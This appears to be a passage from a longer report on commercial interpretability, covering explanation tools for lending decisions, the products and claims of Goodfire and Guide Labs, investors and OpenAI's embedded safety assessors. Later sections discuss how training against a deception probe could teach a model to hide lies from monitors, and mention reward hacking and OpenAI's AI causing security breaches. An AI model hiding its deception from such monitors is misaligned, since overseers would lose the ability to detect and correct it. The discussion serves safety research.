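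The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is closer to real work. Several of its authors are at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and its 37 participants included professional fraud analysts. They completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of the eight versions of SHAP or with no explanation. No version made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The usual technical measures of a good explanation did not predict which ones people found clear or useful. These findings are more credible because a vendor has little reason to publish them unless it believes them.

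Other experiments had similar results. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which people decided less accurately with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone, and another in which explanations made people accept more of an AI system's wrong advice. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions. The effect probably depends a good deal on the task and on whether the explanation gives people something they can check.

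### Why businesses have to explain decisions

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official commentary discourages listing more than four reasons, which is why Blattner and colleagues asked the vendors for four. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give these reasons and must check the accuracy of any technique they use to approximate a model's reasons.

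The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025. It was one of nearly 70 guidance documents the bureau revoked that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* (2026). The statutes and Regulation B, which implements them, did not depend on the circular, so lenders still have to give reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a study of how to produce such reasons, cites the regulation's notice rule as it stood in September 2026. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a new "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 with much the same message as the withdrawn one. Its number and wording are so similar to the withdrawn circular's that the article may have confused the two.

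Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes that these include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness.

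The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus kept that date but postponed some obligations, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The Council of the EU adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026, leaving only signature and publication. Under the political agreement behind them, many of the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Proskauer explains. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so it is less clear how much lenders have to do under that article before then.

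### Is a purchased explanation enough?

Buying an explanation does not guarantee that a lender in the United States complies with the law, which prescribes no method and holds the lender responsible for the notice. The lender has to turn a technical input, such as the average change in store-card balances over a year, into a reason that a customer can understand. Few of the vendors that Blattner and colleagues tested offer this service, and the researchers could not test the finished notices because their data supplier had masked the names of some inputs. A bank may also reject everyone with a recent bankruptcy before it runs the model, in which case the model's SHAP scores will not include that reason.

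The rules also let a lender compare a rejected applicant with the average applicant or with people who only just passed. SHAP scores depend on that comparison, so two lawful notices could give the same person different reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons by a kind of Shapley score. They concluded that the purpose of the notice justifies some of the choices in that procedure but leaves others open.

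A notice with four reasons can be accurate and still leave a rejected applicant with no realistic idea of how to get a loan. Blattner and colleagues asked the vendors to find changes that would get each rejected person accepted within 12 months, which goes beyond what the law requires. For the logistic regression, the tools suggested eight changes on average, and the model then accepted 80% of the applicants. For the neural network, they suggested 137 changes on average, and it accepted 27%. One tool got 98% of applicants accepted by the decision-tree model, but only with an average of 235 changes each. Many of the suggested changes were larger than any that real borrowers had made in a year.

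Vendors answer that lenders cannot responsibly use machine learning without such tools. Zest AI's *So, you've made a credit decision… Can you explain it?* (2024) argues that explaining a model's decisions is crucial to fair lending. The test results partly support this, because the best SHAP tools found inputs closely related to the rejections in both simple and complex models. Blattner and colleagues also warn against using their results to argue against complex models, since a simple model with few inputs leaves out many of the ways a person could become a better credit risk.

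Researchers at Arthur take a more modest view in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), treating explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. They train models so that different explanation methods agree more, which would spare a data scientist from choosing between two conflicting charts. Agreement is not evidence that the charts are right, because two methods can share an error.

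### What "explainable AI" came to mean

For many businesses, "explainable AI" now means a bar chart that ranks a model's inputs for one decision. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 called the set of top inputs the most critical information they relied on. The chart suits a legal notice that lists up to four reasons, and software can produce it for almost any model. It doesn't show how the model combines the inputs. Most research on neurons and circuits tries to find that out, and some newer startups hope to sell that kind of explanation.

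The name also raises expectations. Some respondents to Kaur and colleagues' survey thought the tools could automatically check a model for unfair outcomes, which neither tool could do. Blattner and colleagues found that the bar-chart approach is a poor guide to fixing unfairness. Removing the few inputs that the vendors blamed most for racial disparities made the models much less accurate and hardly any fairer. Software that searched automatically for fairer models did better because it considered many more inputs at once.

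Vendors still provide businesses with things that research papers and hobbyists' code seldom do, including maintenance and support for customers who could not write their own software. Fiddler, for example, monitors models during development and after customers have put them into use. Some of the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested could also account for much of the change in a model's predictions when the researchers applied it to borrowers from a different period. A bank can use this to notice that a recession has made its model unreliable, even if no one asks about individual loans.

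To explain a rejection months later, a lender must also know which version of the model it used, what data went in and what came out. The duty to explain rejections therefore gives lenders a reason to keep records. With good records, an auditor can rerun a decision and explain it using a better method than the one the lender bought.

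## Companies that sell access to model internals

Goodfire, Guide Labs and a few other startups sell information about what happens inside a model between its inputs and its output. Goodfire mostly examines models that other people have trained, while Guide Labs trains its own and designs them so that part of the computation is readable from the start. Customers vouch for some of this work, and both companies publish benchmarks, but outsiders have tested very little of it.

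### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* introduced the company's first public preview, a chat window where people could try steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct with features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Balsam, Deng and colleagues announced a service for programmers in *Goodfire Ember* (December 2024). A customer's program could send text to a model on Goodfire's servers, such as Llama 3.3 70B, then inspect the active features and turn them up or down without retraining. Longterm Wiki calls Ember the first hosted service of its kind.

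Ember customers did not have to train an SAE or run a 70-billion-parameter model themselves, but Ember still had the weaknesses of SAE steering. AxBench, published a month after the launch, found that prompting steered models better than SAEs did. It did not test Ember's models, but it gave customers a good reason to try a prompt first.

Goodfire also gave away some of its SAEs. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, nearly 50 times as much as the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model at two bytes per weight, so few hobbyists could have trained these SAEs.

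Goodfire's current product is Silico, a workspace with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* lists uses for Silico, such as finding undertrained parts of a model or spotting predictions that depend on accidental patterns in the data, but gives no measurements of how well it does them. Silico costs businesses $1,000 a month per user, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer. Goodfire's engineers also carry out custom projects, which can cost millions. Most of the published evidence comes from these custom projects, so it is a better guide to what Goodfire's researchers can do than to what a Silico subscriber will get.

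### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from customers' messages to its AI agents before processing them further. It could not use real customers' data for training, so Goodfire trained its detectors on artificial messages in English and Japanese.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, explains the method. Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the model that answers the customer and reads the message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. At layer 12, an SAE turns each token's activations into 32,768 features. A classifier then uses these features to predict whether the token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data. Llama generates no text, which keeps the cost down.

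On real messages, this detector found more of the personal data than any probe on the raw activations. That surprised the team, because Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues had found no such advantage for SAEs. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including that the artificial messages differed greatly from the real ones, that some of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, and that the SAE had fewer features than most. On English text alone, the SAE version did not beat the ordinary probes. The notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Goodfire employees, also list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. The Rakuten result is therefore an exception to the earlier findings, but probably a narrow one.

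Goodfire also compared the SAE detector with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model it had fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa found as many items as the SAE detector when a detector had to mark an item's exact boundaries, and more when marking half of the item was enough. The best argument for probes is that once Llama is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no extra cost and without affecting the existing ones.

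The technical report also compares the SAE detector with simply asking Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. The measure is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The earlier neuron that fired on both French and Italian, with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5, would score 64%. The SAE detector scored 96% and the prompted Llama 51%. Llama's activations evidently contain information that the model does not use well when prompted, but the detector had training examples and Llama had only a prompt. DeBERTa's results show that ordinary training can also close the gap.

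Goodfire's announcement, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, advertises "best-in-class recall", but in the technical report DeBERTa tied with the SAE detector on one measure of recall and beat it on the other. The announcement gives the saving over larger language models as 15 to 500 times, and the report gives 10 to 500. The 44 million people in the title are all of Rakuten's monthly users in Japan, not the users of its AI agents.

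Rakuten put the detector into service, and four of its employees co-authored the report. Its decision to use the detector is good evidence that the detector is fast and cheap enough, but weaker evidence that the SAE was necessary.

### A hallucination probe as monitor and reward

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Training a model to avoid hallucinations is hard because checking facts is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a cheap substitute. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims written by Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

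One probe finds the checkable claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false. If the estimate passes 0.7, Gemma has to decide, in a separate conversation, whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. During training, the reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

so an unreadable or irrelevant correction earns nothing, however much the probe likes it. When the system is in use, Gemma can write 32 versions of a correction. The most common decision wins, and the version with the highest probe score goes into the answer, which then continues from there.

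During training, the reward probes read the activations of an unchanged copy of Gemma, so the model being trained could raise its score only by writing different text. After training, the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. People still disagree about whether training on probe scores will eventually make the probes useless for monitoring, as *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* discusses.

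| Version of Gemma | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained, no corrections | 10% |
| Untrained, corrections inserted in the answer | 31% |
| Trained, corrections kept outside the answer | 31% |
| Trained, best of 32 corrections inserted in the answer | 58% |

Of the 58 percentage points, 10 come from the model making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from fixing or retracting false claims. The other 35 come indirectly, because Gemma writes more accurately after a correction appears in its answer. This may be partly because it becomes more cautious, as it made about 59 checkable claims per answer with inserted corrections, down from 64.

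The monitor catches 56 of every 100 hallucinations from the trained model. Of those 56, Gemma corrects about 12, properly retracts 20 and mishandles 24. About 15% of the claims the monitor flags are not hallucinations. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections made the rest of an answer degenerate.

Goodfire said in its funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that it had cut hallucinations "by half using interpretability-informed training". The paper reports a larger reduction of 58%, but training alone achieved only 10%, so the announcement and the paper differ on the cause. Training deserves more credit than the 10% suggests, because a trained model also writes better corrections. Still, a customer who used the trained model without the monitor would lose most of the benefit.

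Goodfire's blog post *Features as Rewards* also claims that standard benchmarks showed no degradation. This is nearly right. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and the nine other scores changed by a point or less. The claim that probes are about 90 times cheaper than Gemini matches the paper, which puts the cost of scoring the first 300 training steps at $3,818 with probes and $344,064 with Gemini.

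The weakest part of the evidence is the grading, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the labels used to train the probes and graded the final answers, with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes will have learned to do the same, and the evaluation will not reveal the problem. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk. The paper is a preprint. Gemma's weights are public, so other researchers could repeat the test with human fact-checkers.

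Goodfire has since applied probes to reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns its reward by cheating. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of cheating.

### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Prima Mente, a company that develops AI for neuroscience, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. With a classifier on top, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. But Prima Mente did not know which of many possible signals the model used, and the company needed a short list to test in the laboratory.

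Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company found these biomarkers by studying Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's from DNA fragments. Probes could read both the fragments' lengths and their methylation, a common chemical mark, from the model's activations. To find out which the model used, Goodfire trained an SAE and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of it, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on methylation.

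Goodfire then tried to predict the disease without Pleiades. It took seven measurements of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates, and selected from these on 100 random resamplings of the training data. It fit a simple logistic regression to the 11 measurements selected in at least 90% of the resamplings. The training data came from 81 people at Oxford, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and the test data from 25 people in a separate study.

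| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person. A single patient who fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom would then lower the score by 13/156, or 0.08. With so few people, the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, and the difference between their scores could be due to chance.

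Goodfire's *Life Sciences* advertises the result as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a large general-purpose model, and says it outperforms earlier classes of biomarker. The technical report gives the same scores but calls the work an "early proof-of-concept" and warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

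The classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general. Goodfire published the report on its own website, and tests on larger groups were under way. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, and somebody might have tried them on Alzheimer's without an SAE, but interpretability provided a reason to try them first.

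### Reading models of DNA

Goodfire's best-reviewed work concerns Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how the company trained SAEs on the model's layer 26 and measured how closely the locations where each feature was active matched those of known biological structures. Many features matched sophisticated biological concepts. The analysis is part of Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026), *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Several co-authors work at Goodfire.

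In April 2026, Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic used Evo 2 to predict which genetic variants cause disease. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, and nobody knows whether roughly 2 million of them are harmful. The method runs the normal and the altered DNA through Evo 2, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and trains a probe on the difference.

The probe also has to combine activations from many positions in the DNA. Averaging each feature separately loses information about which features occur together. Suppose two features have activations of (1, 0) at one position and (0, 1) at the next. Each feature averages 0.5, as it would if the activations were (1, 1) and (0, 0), where the features do occur together. The average of their product is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Goodfire's probe uses this kind of information about co-occurrence.

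Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports that the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on about 839,000 variants. The abstract of the preprint, *EVEE*, gives the same score for 833,000. The probe outperformed existing tools and scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data. Its predictions also generalized to laboratory measurements of mutations in four genes. The overall score includes easy cases, such as mutations that cut a protein short, though Goodfire reports that the probe also outperformed existing tools within separate types of mutation. The uncertain variants are likely to be harder, and there are no known answers to check those predictions against.

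The evidence for the explanations is much weaker. Additional probes estimate which biological functions a variant disrupts, and a language model turns the estimates into a paragraph. Another language model graded 154 of these explanations at an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from the variant's basic information alone. Goodfire tells readers to treat the explanations as hypotheses for experts to review. The preprint was under peer review in April.

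### Guide Labs' built-in concepts

Guide Labs objects to studying finished models. Julius Adebayo, the company's chief executive, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse-engineering has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. He had earlier led the academic study that tested heat maps on models with randomised weights.

Instead, the company labels the training data with concepts that people understand and builds those concepts into the model, according to Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*. The model's outputs then pass through a layer of named concepts. In a simplified version, the layer might give "French" an activation of 1 and "furniture" 0.8 for the sentence about the sleeping cat. If the weights from these concepts are 2 and 3 for "canapé" and −1 and 3.5 for "sofa", the logits are 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 for "canapé" and −1 + 2.8 = 1.8 for "sofa",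 so "canapé" is more likely. Setting "French" to 0 changes the logits to 2.4 and 2.8, which makes "sofa" more likely.

These numbers are part of the model's computation, whereas in an SAE they would approximate activations that the model computes in some other way. There is therefore no reconstruction error, and changing a concept has to affect the output. However, a concept's name may not fit everything that activates it, and the layers that determine whether "furniture" is active are still an ordinary neural network.

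Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced the company's main model in February. Guide Labs claims it can trace any token the model generates to the relevant parts of the prompt, to concepts and to the training data. Ordinary interpretability tools are rarely built to trace output to training data, and a publisher or regulator might value that ability most.

It is hard to work out how much Steerling-8B's design reduces its performance. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That wording suggests it still trails some of them. *Guide Labs vs Voyage AI*, a page in Respan's product directory, puts the model at 90% of standard capability but gives no source.

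Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the computing power used for training increased a thousandfold. That would be encouraging, since many people expect larger models to be harder to interpret. It does not show that making a model interpretable leaves its capability undiminished, because a model can improve with scale and still be less capable than an ordinary one trained with the same computing power.

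Guide Labs released the Clarity platform on 3 June 2026. It runs on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes the platform as an invitation-only research preview, so outside testing is difficult for now. Customers also have to use Guide Labs' model, whereas Goodfire can work with a model the customer already has.

Two other startups sell products that are further from model internals. Martian sells a routing service, and its customers never handle activations. Good routing is little evidence that Martian understands how the models work, because a router can also learn from the models' past scores. Martian's researchers have also proposed a way to audit interpretability claims. Jessica Rumbelow of the glitch-token project founded Leap Laboratories, which uses interpretability to look for patterns in scientific data.

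### Which claims have had an outside test?

| Claim | Customer or partner | Company's own benchmark | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data detector | Rakuten uses it | Beats ordinary probes, but not DeBERTa | – |
| Fewer hallucinations | – | 58% reduction, with Gemini as judge | – |
| Alzheimer's biomarker | Prima Mente plans experiments | AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people | – |
| Features in Evo 2 | Arc Institute scientists took part | Features match known biology | Peer review at *Nature* |
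| Harmful genetic variants | Mayo Clinic is a partner | AUROC of 0.997 | Under peer review in April 2026 |
| Steerling-8B's performance | – | "Within range" of models with more data | – |

The Evo 2 analysis is the only one of these results known to have passed outside review, and the reviewers assessed the paper but may not have rerun the analysis. The Alzheimer's and genetic-variant studies used data from outside Goodfire, which is a stricter test than a benchmark the company designed itself, but Goodfire still chose and ran the comparisons.

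Partners' statements also need to be read with some care. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 published an account of how Goodfire had used Ai2's open models and data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Ai2 is independent of Goodfire, but the account also advertises Ai2's models.

The companies' most distinctive contribution is to scientific models. Few hobbyists or academic interpretability groups have both SAE expertise and a partner like Prima Mente, which has unpublished patient data and a laboratory to test the results. SAEs may also be more useful for these models than for chatbots. Prompting outperformed SAEs on Gemma, but researchers can't question Evo 2 about a gene in English. Goodfire has extended the approach to materials, and its *Understand and debug your AI model* reports about 30% more viable candidates from a model that uses feedback from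 its own internals.

Work on products in daily use is also valuable because it can reveal differences between methods that standard academic datasets miss. Rakuten had to train on artificial messages and catch personal data in real ones, which exposed one such difference between SAEs and ordinary probes. Academic researchers cannot easily repeat the test because the messages are private. The genetic predictions are much easier to check because Goodfire has put them online for all 4.2 million variants, including the uncertain ones. As laboratories and clinics settle more of the uncertain cases, anyone can count how many the probe got right.

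## Investors, customers and conflicts of interest

Goodfire designed and ran most of the comparisons behind its own results. Most research groups do the same, and nearly all depend on others for money, computing power or future jobs. That dependence can affect which questions they study, which results they publish and how strongly they word their claims.

### Goodfire's investors

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, a site that profiles startups. The company raised $7 million that August and $50 million in April 2025, when Anthropic became one of its investors. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led that round, and Goodfire names Salesforce's venture fund and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the other investors. The February round was about seven times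 the cash MATS received in 2025 and nearly 60 times EleutherAI's four-year interpretability grant.

Venture investors profit by selling their shares for much more than they paid, so Goodfire needs a large market, and it isn't obvious where that market is. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a forum thread about Goodfire's funding round, one critic could not see how investors expected to profit unless the company helped to train frontier models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that scientific discoveries might pay well, or that investors were willing to make a very speculative bet.

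It is hard to tell how far the investors have changed what Goodfire studies. The company says its two main aims are to design models deliberately and to learn new science from them. McGrath was already interested in the second aim at DeepMind, where he worked on extracting new chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero. Goodfire also has a public-benefit business model, which Balsam and McGrath discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

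The effect on wording is easier to see. Goodfire's funding announcement credited training with a drop in hallucinations, though most of the drop required a monitor. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) repeated the figure the same day. The article also said the scientific literature had no data on what the length of DNA fragments could reveal about disease, though cancer researchers were already studying this.

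### Inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information also reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

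Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. "Valuable" could refer to money or to usefulness. Even a declined offer gives employees an idea of what their shares might sell for. Ignoring dilution and investors' prior claims, a 0.1% stake would be worth $1.25 million at the February valuation and $5 million at the reported price.

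In November, OpenAI made Goodfire one of its four embedded assessors. Goodfire's staff will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models and to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Contract work can still make models safer, but it is different from telling the public whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

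Little is known about Goodfire's freedom to publish. OpenAI says that Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses", which leaves open who decides what counts as a finding and whether OpenAI can hold one back. OpenAI has rules for the programme on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Such a delay is normal in computer security.

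Two of the other assessors have described their terms in more detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which access requests OpenAI declined.

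Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes. The foundation controls the company, and nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's governance. This overlap may limit the committee's independence in hearing disputes.

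Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions.

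Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

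Goodfire also has a conflict of interest that better publication terms would not remove. Its researchers will study OpenAI's training runs while Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, is an investor in Goodfire. Readers would need to know how large Anthropic's stake is, whether it gives Anthropic a right to information, and what separates the researchers studying OpenAI's runs from the rest of Goodfire.

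### The dispute over intentional design

On the day it announced the $150 million, Goodfire published McGrath's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. In it, McGrath proposes "intentional design", which means using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. He compares ordinary training to selective breeding and his proposal to genetic engineering.

In ordinary training, software calculates how to change the weights so that the model does better on an example, then makes a small change in that direction. The calculation produces a list of numbers called a gradient. One example can teach several things at once. If a text solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate, a model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. McGrath estimates how much each feature is involved with the score

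s = (1/T) Σ fₜ · (d · gₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, fₜ is the feature's activation at token t, d is its direction in a sparse autoencoder, and gₜ is the gradient at that token. Suppose the signs are chosen so that a positive score means the feature will get stronger. In a text of two tokens, the maths feature might have activations of 2 and 1, and d · gₜ might be 0.5 and 1, for a score of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If the pirate feature has activations of 3 and 3, with 1 and 0.5 for d · gₜ, its score is (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25. By this measure, training on the text would strengthen the pirate feature more than the maths feature. McGrath wants developers to be able to keep the maths and leave out the rest, and eventually to have a language model make such choices according to written principles.

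#### Can training make a model hide?

Critics start from the premise that training finds whatever change improves the score, including unwanted ones. Suppose a model's activations are (3, 0) when it lies and (0, 0) when it tells the truth, and a probe detects lies by reading the first number. If training penalises high readings, the model can either stop lying or keep lying and move the signal to the second number, so that a lie becomes (0, 3). Later layers can still use this signal, but the probe reads 0 and classifies the lie as truth.

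McGrath accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way, and that deleting the pirate direction from every gradient also fails because the model finds another way to represent piracy. He replies that developers can choose which parts of an update to apply without working against what the model learns from the data, a principle Goodfire calls "not fighting backprop". He names several related methods, including gradient routing and concept ablation fine-tuning, but his essay does not describe Goodfire's own algorithm.

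Choosing which parts of an update to apply is different from penalizing a model whenever a detector goes off, but it still depends on how features are labeled. If a label is wrong, or no feature captures part of what the model is learning, the model can still learn something unwanted. A reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* makes a similar objection: "The selection pressure just goes into the parts that you don't know about".

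The best evidence in the essay comes from the hallucination project, in which the probes still worked on the trained model. This counts against the claim that training on a probe always ruins the probe, but it is only indirect evidence for the method in the pirate example, because the project used probe scores as a reward and did not select parts of a gradient. The project also covered just one behaviour in one model.

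#### Should interpretability be a final exam?

The critics' next premise is that developers need a test they have not trained against. Developers who have trained a model to behave well can still check its written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If they have trained on the reasoning too, they can check the activations. Once they also train on the activations, they have nothing deeper to check. Critics conclude that developers should not use interpretability in training.

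McGrath suggests using different tools for training and for testing before release. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A test before release can take much longer, so it could use AI agents that investigate a model or language models that answer questions about its activations. He concedes that this separation has limits if all the tools share an assumption, such as superposition. For example, two tools that both look for directions could miss the same lie if the model stores it in some other form. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

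Nanda argues that this is a normal area of safety research, in which he and others have worked for some time. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of behaviour but forbid measures of activations. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be the final test. If simple probes stop working, more complicated ones may still work, and researchers can only find out by trying.

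Nanda thinks some versions of this training are riskier than others. A model trained against a fixed probe only has to evade that one probe, and a new probe trained afterwards might well find the signal again. Retraining the probe every 100 steps counters each evasion as the model learns it, which could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Nanda is not neutral, since he has done such research himself and Goodfire thanks him for comments on the essay. Still, an experiment can test his distinction between fixed and constantly retrained probes, but not the slogan that such training is "the most forbidden technique".

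#### Selling it to the labs

Some critics accept the research and object only to Goodfire selling the method to frontier labs. One argued that labs adopt anything useful unless someone has already shown it to be harmful, and that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda expected labs to resist adopting the method because their training systems are complicated and mistakes are expensive. Another commenter thought the changes would take a few days at most, and Nanda agreed that the simplest version would be only fairly annoying to add.

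In the thread that themanxloiner started, McGrath called leading labs "terrible customers". He argued that each would want exclusive rights, which would require an enormous deal and so give the lab a strong reason to develop the technique itself. Goodfire would also find it hard to install its method without revealing how it works. McGrath said he would support using the method in a frontier training run only after finding a strong solution to the testing problem. But he would not rule out leading labs as customers, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or, eventually, a training method that had passed those tests.

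He also confirmed Nanda's impression that training on interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits. The critic found this hard to reconcile with Goodfire's marketing. The funding announcement calls intentional design the "first pillar" of the company's work, but that pillar includes debugging and monitoring as well as training, so both accounts may be accurate.

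The critic predicted that a lab would become a customer by buying Goodfire. Nine months later The Information reported OpenAI's interest, and Goodfire is now helping to monitor training runs at a frontier lab. OpenAI's description of the work does not mention training on Goodfire's probes, so it does not contradict McGrath's promise. But a weaker form of the same problem could arise if a probe detects deception and the teams keep changing the training data and retraining until the probe no longer detects any. They would then have picked a model partly because it doesn't trigger the probe, even though nobody trained on the probe. Choosing among ten runs puts far less pressure on a probe than millions of training steps would, so a separate test that nobody used during the process should be enough to catch the problem.

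The same critic doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to study these risks, partly because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath replied that such clauses were no longer in the default paperwork, but declined to discuss the details. OpenAI once had harsher terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, described an agreement that barred former employees from ever criticising the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI has since dropped those terms. Such agreements matter to readers because a company's former researchers are often the only people who know which results it left out.

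### Pressures on the other groups

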